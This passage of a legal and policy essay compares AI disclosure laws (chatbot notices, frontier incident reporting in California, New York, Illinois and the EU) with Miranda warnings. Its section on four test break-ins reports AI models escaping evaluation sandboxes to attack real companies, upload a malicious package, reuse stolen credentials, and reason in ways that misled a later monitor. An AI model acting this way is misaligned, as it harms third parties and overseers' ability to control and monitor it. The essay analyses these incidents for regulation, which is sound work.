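Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested a notice closer to those in the companion laws. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life, such as a quarrel over excluding someone, with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and justified. Some saw a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" throughout the conversation. They did not differ detectably from people who saw no banner in how much they trusted the chatbot,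 whether they would use it again, how sure they were of being in the right, or how willing they were to apologize.

Surprising readers is also not enough to make a label effective. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Without a label, only 31 percent of readers thought AI had written the argument, and 39 percent thought a human had. With an AI label, 94.6 percent thought AI had written it. Many readers therefore learned something from the label, but the argument persuaded them about as much as it persuaded readers who saw no AI label. People may reasonably judge an argument by its evidence, whoever wrote it. Readers also saw the AI described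 as an expert, which may have reassured them.

### When the caller cannot tell

A notice can have a very large effect in other settings. In a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, a Chinese financial company telephoned more than 6,200 customers to offer them a loan, using human employees for some calls and an AI voice agent for others. When the agent did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as well as proficient employees and about four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 percent.

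Customers who knew they were talking to a machine thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same script. The announcement clearly affected their decision about the loan, though whether it helped them depends on whether they needed the money. The result therefore supports a fixed notice more for a voice agent like the furniture retailer's Anna than for a companion app. It also shows how much a seller may gain by not telling customers they are talking to a machine.

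The effect may be smaller now that more people expect to meet AI on the telephone. Still, *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field trial of AI sales agents on commercial websites, treats it as established that early disclosure reduces purchases. Both of its agents identified themselves as AI in the greeting and again on request, so its sales figures already reflect any sales lost to disclosure, and the trial cannot measure that loss separately.

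*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found no evidence that viewers could reliably tell from a face alone whether AI had generated it, but labels still influenced how they evaluated the faces. Viewers who depend on a label may also be unable to detect a wrong one, which matters for any platform that assigns labels automatically.

People react differently to a person who admits to using AI than to a chatbot that identifies itself. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found in 13 experiments that people and organizations were trusted less when they disclosed using AI, because others saw their work as less legitimate. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked AI or had confidence in its accuracy. An honest employee may therefore be trusted less than a colleague who stays silent, which is a reason for a legislature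 that wants disclosure to require it from everyone. These experiments are weak evidence about whether a user will trust a chatbot that she already knows to be one.

### Disclosing the purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group produced the most encouraging results for anyone who wants to write a better notice. These participants saw the same AI label, along with the campaign's instructions to the chatbot, which set out the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and the requirement that it hide its aim.

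The chatbot then shifted their views by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. They mentally argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, though they were not noticeably angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the unlabeled group, so leaving early does not explain the smaller shift. They also thought less of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties for it.

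This disclosure is closer to the second Miranda warning than a "not human" notice is. It also addresses Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection in the way Craswell suggested. If a campaign loses public sympathy because it has to reveal an instruction to conceal its purpose, it has a reason to drop the instruction.

The group saw the position, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. The disclosure also depended on the researchers' honesty. A company would write its own disclosure, and might describe a chatbot designed to keep lonely people talking as one that offers "supportive conversation". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

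Disclosing a chatbot's tendencies worked less well in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Two groups saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one group's banner added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. Both warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot and the wish to use it again. The largest effect was 0.18 standard deviations, so the average person who saw the warning trusted the chatbot about as much as someone at the 43rd percentile of those who did not.

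But the warned participants remained about as convinced that they had been right in the quarrel, and were no more willing to make amends. The warnings may have led to a small improvement that the experiment was too small to detect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not change that feeling. Many people will also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them.

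The two experiments differ in several ways, so comparing them can only suggest an explanation. One disclosure quoted actual instructions about the upcoming conversation, while the other described something that might happen. The topics also differed. Most people can discount an argument about a policy they had hardly considered, but it is harder for them to discount someone who agrees that their sister was in the wrong.

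### Reminders for people who are lonely

Supporters of the companion laws hope that repeated notices will limit emotional attachment. But in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius (University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee) and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo (Michigan State University) argue that reminders may not help attached users and could harm some.

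According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, several studies have shown that people in relationships with chatbots know their companions are not human and form strong attachments anyway. Campos-Castillo told Higley in *Ask the expert* (2026) that there is no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments.

The argument that reminders could deepen attachment has more steps. People may confide in a chatbot because they know it is not human and will not judge them or gossip. Confiding in someone is known to strengthen closeness, so reminding people might lead them to confide more and become more attached.

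The first step has some support. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), an analysis of survey data from 2025, links deeper confiding to seeing AI as non-human yet similar in structure to oneself. But respondents answered only once, so the data cannot show which came first, and confiding a lot may have changed how people saw the AI. Nobody has shown the last step, that a reminder makes anyone confide more.

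That step is also in some tension with the claim that reminders are useless. If a reminder changes nothing because the user already knows she is talking to software, it should not make her confide more either. It can do harm only if having that fact on her mind at that moment makes a difference. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who defended the notices, relies on the same assumption when he argues that they interrupt an attachment as it forms. Nobody has measured this effect, and he and the two researchers disagree about its direction.

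Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders could cause distress. Some users take comfort from a companion chatbot and are sad that it is not a person, and a reminder might be painful for someone who feels she has nobody else. At worst, the researchers suggest, it could encourage suicidal thoughts in a user who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They point out that one young person who died by suicide expressed this desire in a final message. We cannot tell from one message whether a reminder would cause or prevent a death, but it is a reason to test reminders carefully on distressed users. Laestadius wants researchers to find out when a chatbot should send reminders and when it should pause them.

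The evidence that chatbots themselves can affect loneliness is better, though mixed. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a trial with 12,365 French adults. Half held personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The chatbot group found the conversations pleasant, but ended the month lonelier and less satisfied with life than the others, and spent less time with friends and family. But nearly 1,000 older people in a New York pilot program reported feeling less lonely after using a chatbot.

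The researchers had asked the French participants to talk to AI, so the participants knew they were doing so. Knowing this did not prevent the harm, which counts against a notice that only tells people they are talking to AI. But the trial did not compare people who saw reminders with people who did not, so it cannot show whether reminders would have reduced the harm.

### The three-hour interval

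No published experiment appears to have tested the three-hour interval that New York and several other states chose, or any other interval. Ibrahim and colleagues' banner stayed on the screen for eight messages, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had one short conversation, so neither experiment shows how people respond to seeing the same notice every evening for a year. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even a disclosure that works may lose its effect as people get used to it.

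New York's interval would be hard to study with ordinary users, judging by the best-known trial of longer use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who typed their messages averaged 4.35 minutes a day, or about two hours in total, which is less than New York's interval for a single conversation.

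*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that even with this light use, the preference for humans fell by 10.3 percent and the preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent among participants assigned to personal conversations. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show how much these preferences would have changed without it. But if attachment can begin with five minutes of use a day, a reminder after three hours comes too late to interrupt it.

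Heavy users, who are more likely to see a reminder, seem to have more serious problems. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) divided participants into ten groups by how long they used ChatGPT. By the end of the study, the heaviest users socialized less and showed more emotional dependence. But participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have been a cause of heavy use as well as a result.

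US state laws on AI companion chatbots offer better conditions for research than the Supreme Court's 1966 Miranda ruling did, because they start on different dates and set different intervals between reminders. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports, for instance, that Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors, while Oregon requires them every three hours. Researchers could compare teenagers in these states before and after the laws take effect. They would have to account for other duties that take effect at the same time, such as crisis protocols, and for companies that adopt the strictest schedule in every state.

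Where the law allows, a company could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning adult users to see an opening notice alone or the notice plus reminders every hour or every three hours. It would need to follow them for months, measure loneliness and distress as well as time spent on the app, and stop the reminders for anyone they seemed to hurt. The companies with enough heavy users to run such a trial are also the ones the result would affect, so a legislature that wants the answer may have to require the trial or give independent researchers access to the companies' data.

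## Safety reports and incident notices from frontier developers

Someone who sees the same chatbot notice every evening may stop reading it. Inattention is a smaller worry with disclosures from frontier developers, because reading incident reports is part of a regulator's job. The harder questions are what a developer must reveal, how soon, and how anyone would know if it failed to report.

### Three state laws and the European duties

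California passed the first of the state laws, SB 53, in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The law applies to anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

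The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

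New York and Illinois have copied most of this. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one close to California's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, but its duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

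In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. All providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic and most other leading developers have signed, sets deadlines in days for these reports.

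| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold (fixed) | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, as a rebuttable presumption |
| Revenue threshold for fuller duties (fixed) | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Incident deadline (fixed) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Start of the deadline (judged) | Discovery of the incident | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Awareness that the model caused it or may have |
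| What to report (judged) | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition | Same definition | "Serious incident" |
| What the framework promises (judged) | Company decides, on ten topics | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California | Company decides, within the Code's commitments |
| Maximum penalty (fixed) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

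Each state's deadline is a fixed number, but someone has to judge when it starts. California's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident". A developer whose lawyers are still deciding whether a break-in qualifies could argue that it has discovered a break-in but not yet a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer there gains less by prolonging the legal review. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

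Under the EU's Code, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that this includes disruption they reasonably suspect their model caused. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP, and up to fifteen for other harms. But another firm, Latham & Watkins, finds that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on a parallel duty for high-risk AI systems, but the draft expressly does not cover the duty for general-purpose models.

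### Thresholds that age

The computing threshold comes closer to a bright line than anything in Miranda. If a company trains one model on 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, it reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The company can make this calculation before it starts training, whereas a trooper at the roadside has to guess how a driver will see the situation. Computing for later fine-tuning counts too, so a developer just under the line has to keep a running total.

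The threshold is weak because it uses computing power as a proxy for danger. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be far behind the best models of their day but will still count as frontier models under the law. The threshold also misses models that reach dangerous capabilities with less computing power. The California legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

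California's remedy is an annual review. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Bright-line rules usually meet these criteria, so a legislature that insists on them will probably choose another numerical threshold. The current threshold stays in force until the legislature changes it, because the department can only make recommendations.

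The EU's approach resembles Clark's proposal for confessions. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, but its provider may present evidence that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. This makes the rules easier to adapt to technical change, but a company below the threshold is less certain that they won't apply to it.

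The revenue threshold in the state laws leaves a gap in enforcement. All three laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their civil penalty sections apply only to large developers. A start-up with $100 million in revenue could train a model above the computing threshold, hide a critical incident, and face no penalty under those sections.

### What companies tell the public

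Outsiders often cannot check whether a developer has used enough computing power in training to trigger these laws. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, scored developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The subjects they disclosed least about included the computing power used in training, the training data, and what happens once people use the models. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

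The researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the fall does not mean that each company became less open. The index came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it is a baseline for the state laws and does not test their effects. Because the index measures openness, a company can score well by describing a dangerous practice in full.

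Even full compliance with SB 53 would fill few of the gaps identified in the index. The law does not require companies to publish their training data or the amount of computing they used. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to use outside evaluators. The EU collects more information, including the amount of computing, but that figure goes into documentation for the AI Office that the public does not see.

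The state laws list the topics a framework must cover but leave most of its content to the company. The company must explain, for example, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased models, and handles risks from using its models internally. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's wording is stricter, but a court would still have to decide how much detail is enough.

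A developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. If it promises that two outside teams will test every model before release, hiring only one is a violation, but if it promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate", a violation would be very hard to prove. The developer may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

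Redactions also combine fixed rules with judgment. A developer may redact information only for set reasons, which include protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but it initially decides for itself whether a redaction is "necessary" for one of them. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers of the public version can therefore see that information is missing, but they cannot judge whether removing it was necessary.

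### From principles to rules

A legislature could deliberately leave this much to companies because nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett and four co-authors, 2024) argues for this approach. It recommends that governments first require developers to follow high-level principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, while regulators closely supervise compliance and urgently build their own expertise. The requirements should then probably become more specific over time.

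Their argument rests on three assumptions: that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are in the best position to invent better ones. Under those conditions, a detailed rule may soon be obsolete, or may reward companies for complying with its wording without improving safety. They accept that principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce. They also think the right level of detail can differ from one requirement to another.

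For example, a regulator might begin by requiring developers to assess whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon and to explain their method. After reading several years of reports, it may find that one kind of test gave early warning and another did not, and require the better test before any release. But it can learn this only if the reports are detailed and comparable. Illinois helps a little by requiring developers to publish their summaries in machine-readable form.

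In 1966, Clark similarly advised the Court to learn more before going further. He could count on defendants to keep bringing confession cases, each with lawyers on both sides and a record. AI regulators have no steady supply of such cases and must obtain the information themselves. Supervision is therefore the most important part of the plan by Schuett and his co-authors, but California has adopted little of that supervision. Brookings describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future regulation, but no California agency has the power to approve or reject a developer's framework. New York comes closer because its new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office charges large developers for its running costs.

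The case for starting with principles is also weaker for incident notices than for safety methods. A legislature can set a deadline for reporting that a model has broken into someone's computers even if it does not know how to make a model safe.

### Four break-ins during tests

In July 2026, two sets of real incidents provided cases against which the state definitions could be tested. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents.

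Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found in 141,006 test runs. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But an environment built by its evaluation partner, Irregular, was open to the internet, and neither company had noticed.

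- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
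- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. It published the case in September, in a longer assessment of the models' behavior.

Only California's law was in force in July, but all three state laws define a critical safety incident the same way, with four categories. The first covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and the third covers loss of control. Both require a death or bodily injury, and nobody reported any. The second covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. An unsupervised cyberattack is the kind of conduct this category covers, but the damage was far below the $1 billion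 threshold.

The fourth category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behavior must occur outside an evaluation meant to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, but no injury is required. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied this test to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's models may have deceived the company by using stolen answers to complete its test, or they may have just used whatever worked. The test had called for hacking, but not for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest element to show, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

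Anthropic's incidents fit the statutes less well than OpenAI's. Claude found an open path, whereas OpenAI's models had broken through a barrier. Anthropic concluded in September that its models had never tried to conceal evidence of their actions. Mythos 5 did deceive whoever installed its package, but the statutes concern deception of the developer.

A lawyer could still use the September assessment to argue that a report was required. Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic later ran a new monitor on the transcript, this reasoning misled the monitor too. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. But Anthropic ran the monitor only afterwards, so it was not a control that the model subverted at the time, and a bad argument can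 mislead without being a deceptive technique. Anthropic called the behavior more severe than any it had previously reported, though not a new kind of misalignment. Probably none of the four incidents met the definition.

The EU's duty may well have covered some of them. The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, even indirectly, to harms such as a death, serious damage to property, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the stolen data included Europeans' personal information, the theft might have breached those laws. The Code's five-day deadline also shows that its drafters had cybersecurity breaches in mind. Signatories' reporting commitments cover a model's whole lifecycle, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which would weaken any objection from Anthropic that the tests took place before the models' release.

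For the three incidents that Anthropic had identified by July 24, the deadlines would have been as follows.

| Law | In force in July 2026 | Report required? | Deadline if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Probably not | August 8 |
| New York | No | Probably not | July 27 |
| Illinois | No | Probably not | July 27 |
| EU | Yes | Possibly | July 29 for a serious cybersecurity breach, August 8 for serious harm to property or a breach of rights |

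Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27, though it had not yet managed to reach one of them when it published its account on July 30. That was nine days before California's deadline but three days after New York's and Illinois's.

These dates depend on Anthropic having known by July 24 what kind of incidents it had found. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September, after weeks of experiments, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. If the definition of a reportable incident depends on deception, a company may need that long to learn whether it has anything to report. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because a report is meant to start the inquiry.

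The change of view also shows why SB 53's good-faith exemption is useful. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Without the exemption, a company might say nothing until it was sure. The three states also let a developer amend its first report.

Arnold and Llerena propose widening the duty so that companies report information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, or reveals a security failure, even if nobody has been hurt. This would have covered both companies' incidents, but "unexpected" and "advanced" are open to dispute. A legislature could add a clearer trigger that a security engineer could apply on the day she found the transcript, such as a developer's model gaining unauthorized access to someone else's computer.

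A company unsure whether it must report an incident can also do so as a precaution under the present laws. The form is short, but the company must explain why the incident qualifies as critical. Its lawyers may object to stating in writing that its model did something very dangerous. American corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination, so they could not refuse on Fifth Amendment grounds.

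### "As skillfully about warnings"

Harlan doubted that Miranda would restrain the worst officers. Those who beat suspects and denied it in court, he wrote, would lie "as skillfully about warnings". A developer willing to hide a dangerous accident can likewise publish a reassuring framework and tell the state it has nothing to report.

Warren's answer was to put the burden of proof on the prosecution, which works because the judge knows an interrogation took place. When a company files no incident report, the attorney general can't tell from its absence whether the company hid an incident or never had one, and has to prove that there was something to report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the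 attorney general's suspicions. The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company subject to it.

Outsiders may not notice incidents like Anthropic's. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the break-ins, and the January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. The definition would not have required Anthropic to look for incidents, since California's deadline starts only when the developer discovers one. A company that searches its records carefully is more likely to find something it must report.

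Harlan's objection is still weaker for frontier developers than it was for police. Two detectives can agree on a story, but a developer would need many more people to keep quiet, and its computers record most of what its models do. The practical problem is giving an independent party access to those people and records.

California tries to do this by protecting employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That is a heavier burden than the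 one Clark wanted to place on prosecutors. The developer must also tell these employees their rights, through a permanent notice at work or in writing every year.

These protections are narrow. An engineer outside that group has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and the new section does not cover disclosures to a journalist. Because the bar for incidents is high, an employee who knew about the PyPI package could not safely assume that keeping it secret broke SB 53, so she would have to argue that it revealed a danger of catastrophe. Illinois has similar protections, but its section does not shift the burden of proof as California's does. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final law has no whistleblower protections or third-party audits.

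Only Illinois requires audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements in a report, and the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Because the auditor can see unredacted documents, it could discover what readers of the public versions could not, such as that a company had blacked out an embarrassing test result and called it a trade secret.

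The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks and transparency reports, while the duty to report incidents is in a different section. The auditor would examine incidents mainly through the company's framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to them. If the company promises in its framework only to search test records occasionally, the auditor can confirm that it did so, but the law does not require her to judge whether that was enough.

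Outside evaluators can examine the models themselves. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with broad access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement helped before the investigation was complete, because Anthropic came across the records containing the January incident while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

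Anthropic chose to invite METR, and a less forthcoming company could decline to invite an evaluator. Hiring an outside firm also doesn't guarantee that problems will be found, since Irregular built the faulty environment and also missed the problem. It is harder for a company to silence an evaluator that has its own records and the authority to publish them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and it did not have to wait for Anthropic to discover what had happened.

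## Who may impose a fixed disclosure rule

Legislatures wrote the duties that American frontier developers now have to report incidents and publish safety frameworks, whereas five judges wrote the Miranda warnings. Critics who call the warnings "judicial overreach" may mean that they are a bad rule, or that a court should not have written them. A law passed by a legislature can still be criticized as a bad rule, but not for having been written by a court.

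### The rule and its author

Harlan made both complaints in the opening sentence of his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, calling it "poor constitutional law" and predicting "harmful consequences for the country at large". If the Arizona legislature had passed a statute in 1966 with the same warnings and limits on questioning, his prediction that lawyers would end many interviews would have applied equally, but his objection that the Court had misread the Constitution would not. A state senator could therefore vote for the warnings and still resent the Court for not leaving the decision to the legislature.

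Harlan thought the Court had acted at a time when judicial restraint was "most called for". By his count, 27 states and commonwealths, besides those that were parties to the cases, had signed a joint brief against new restrictions, and no state had asked for the rules. He contrasted this with the 1963 case on lawyers for poor defendants, in which 22 states had urged the Court to rule as it did.

The federal government, New York and the National District Attorneys Association also asked the Court in their briefs to give legislatures and advisory groups a chance to deal with the problem first. Thurgood Marshall argued the federal government's case against the rule as Solicitor General, but eighteen years later, as a justice, he praised the rule's clarity.

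The American Bar Association, the American Law Institute and a commission appointed by President Johnson were already studying police procedure. Harlan admitted that legislative reform is seldom quick, but he thought it would rest on better data and allow experiments. Legislatures can also use remedies that courts cannot. A state could limit questioning to four hours, pay for a tape recorder in every station, and repeal either measure if it failed.

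Harlan's count of states is weaker evidence than it looks, because the brief was signed by attorneys general, whose offices defend convictions. The American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief supporting the suspects, but no state government did. Legislatures had also had thirty years to act since the Court's first due process ruling on a state confession, and Harlan himself observed that none had gone nearly as far as the Court did in Miranda.

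Warren replied that the decision was no "constitutional straitjacket", since it left room for substitutes. He also denied that the Court could wait. He wrote that judges had ruled on the admissibility of confessions since 1884, and that where constitutional rights were involved there could be "no rule making or legislation which would abrogate them". That is a good reason for a court to decide whether Arizona had compelled Miranda to speak. It is a weaker reason for a court to draft the warnings, since Warren conceded that the Constitution did not necessarily require "any particular solution", which gave his opponents their best argument.

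### Congress's statute and the Court's reply

For three decades, the Justice Department seldom relied on Section 3501, the 1968 statute that required federal judges to admit any voluntary confession. It was tested when Charles Dickerson, accused of bank robbery, made a statement to the FBI before hearing the Miranda warnings. The trial judge excluded the statement, but an appeals court reversed, reasoning that Congress could replace the warnings because the Constitution does not require them. In the Supreme Court, neither the government nor Dickerson defended the statute, so the justices invited Paul Cassell, the law professor who had estimated how many convictions were lost because of Miranda, to argue for it.

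In *Dickerson v. United States* (2000), Rehnquist reasoned from the limits of the Court's own power. The Court may write rules of evidence for federal courts, which Congress can override, but it can bind state courts only by enforcing the Constitution. It had applied Miranda to the states from the start, since three of the four original cases came from state courts. Rehnquist concluded that the rule must rest on the Constitution, so Congress cannot repeal it. He added that the Court normally stands by its precedents, and that later decisions had reduced Miranda's effect on legitimate police work.

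The argument shows that the Court had treated Miranda as a constitutional rule for 34 years, but not that the Court was right to do so. Scalia, in a dissent joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, noted that the majority never quite held that using an unwarned but voluntary confession violates the Constitution. It could hardly do so, because the Court had let prosecutors use such statements to contradict defendants who testified. In his view, the majority was claiming a power to add protective rules to the Constitution and impose them on Congress, an "immense and frightening antidemocratic power". Strauss had answered a similar charge from Grano by pointing out that courts make such rules in many fields. His reply makes Miranda look less unusual, but it does not explain why Congress should be unable to change a rule that is not in the Constitution.

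*Vega v. Tekoh* (2022) kept the warnings but lowered their legal status. Terence Tekoh, a hospital employee in Los Angeles, confessed to a sheriff's deputy that he had sexually assaulted a patient. A jury acquitted him, and he sued the deputy for questioning him without warnings. Alito, writing for six justices, held that a violation of Miranda is not necessarily a violation of the Constitution, and that the benefits of allowing such lawsuits would not justify their costs. He acknowledged a debate about whether the Court may create such rules, but accepted Miranda on its own terms. Congress therefore may not repeal the warnings, but an officer does not violate anyone's constitutional rights merely by omitting them.

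### Duties that a legislature can repeal

AI notice laws do not share this confused status. New York's legislature decided what a companion chatbot must disclose and what penalty the operator faces, and it can change either next year. Utah narrowed its opening-notice requirement after one year. The states have chosen different intervals, triggers and exemptions, which is roughly the experimentation Harlan wanted. His objection that the wrong institution wrote the Miranda rule has little force against these laws.

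Courts can still create duties to warn about AI. If a jury found that Character.AI should have told parents about the dangers of its app, other companies would probably add similar warnings. But the duty would come from ordinary tort law, which a legislature can override.

Clark's complaint about missing evidence applies much better to legislatures, which can know as little as courts. Harlan assumed that legislators would study a problem before acting. New York's legislators chose a three-hour interval although no published experiment had tested that or any other, and in several states the technology industry helped to write the exemptions. Legislators can hold hearings, commission research and demand data from companies, but they often have neither the time nor much desire to do so.

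Acting on too little evidence does less harm when the rule can be repealed, provided somebody checks the results. Such a check may not happen by itself. A company that has already built a notice into its product has little reason to lobby for repeal, and may find the notice useful when a customer sues. A legislature could give the requirement an expiry date, perhaps three years away, and oblige operators to supply the data needed to judge it. Legislators would then have to decide whether they know enough to renew it.

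### An agency's choice between rules and cases

A legislature can also leave the question to an agency, which may then write a rule or decide case by case. The leading decision on that choice is *SEC v. Chenery* (1947). The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganize it. The SEC found no fraud, and no rule forbade the purchases. But the SEC still refused to let the managers convert these shares into stock in the new company, as other shareholders could, and required them to give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4 percent interest.

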